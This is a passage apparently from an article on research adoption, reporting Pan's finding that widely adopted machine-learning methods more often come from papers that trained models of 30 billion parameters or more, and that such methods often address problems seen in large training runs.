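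The two groups differ more clearly in scale. Pan found that 41 per cent of the adopted papers involved training a model with at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The gap remained when he compared only papers with industry authors, so company connections alone do not explain it. Most of the widely adopted methods fix problems that appear in long or large training runs, such as unstable training or a loss of variety in the model's outputs. A university group that can afford to train only small models may never encounter these problems.
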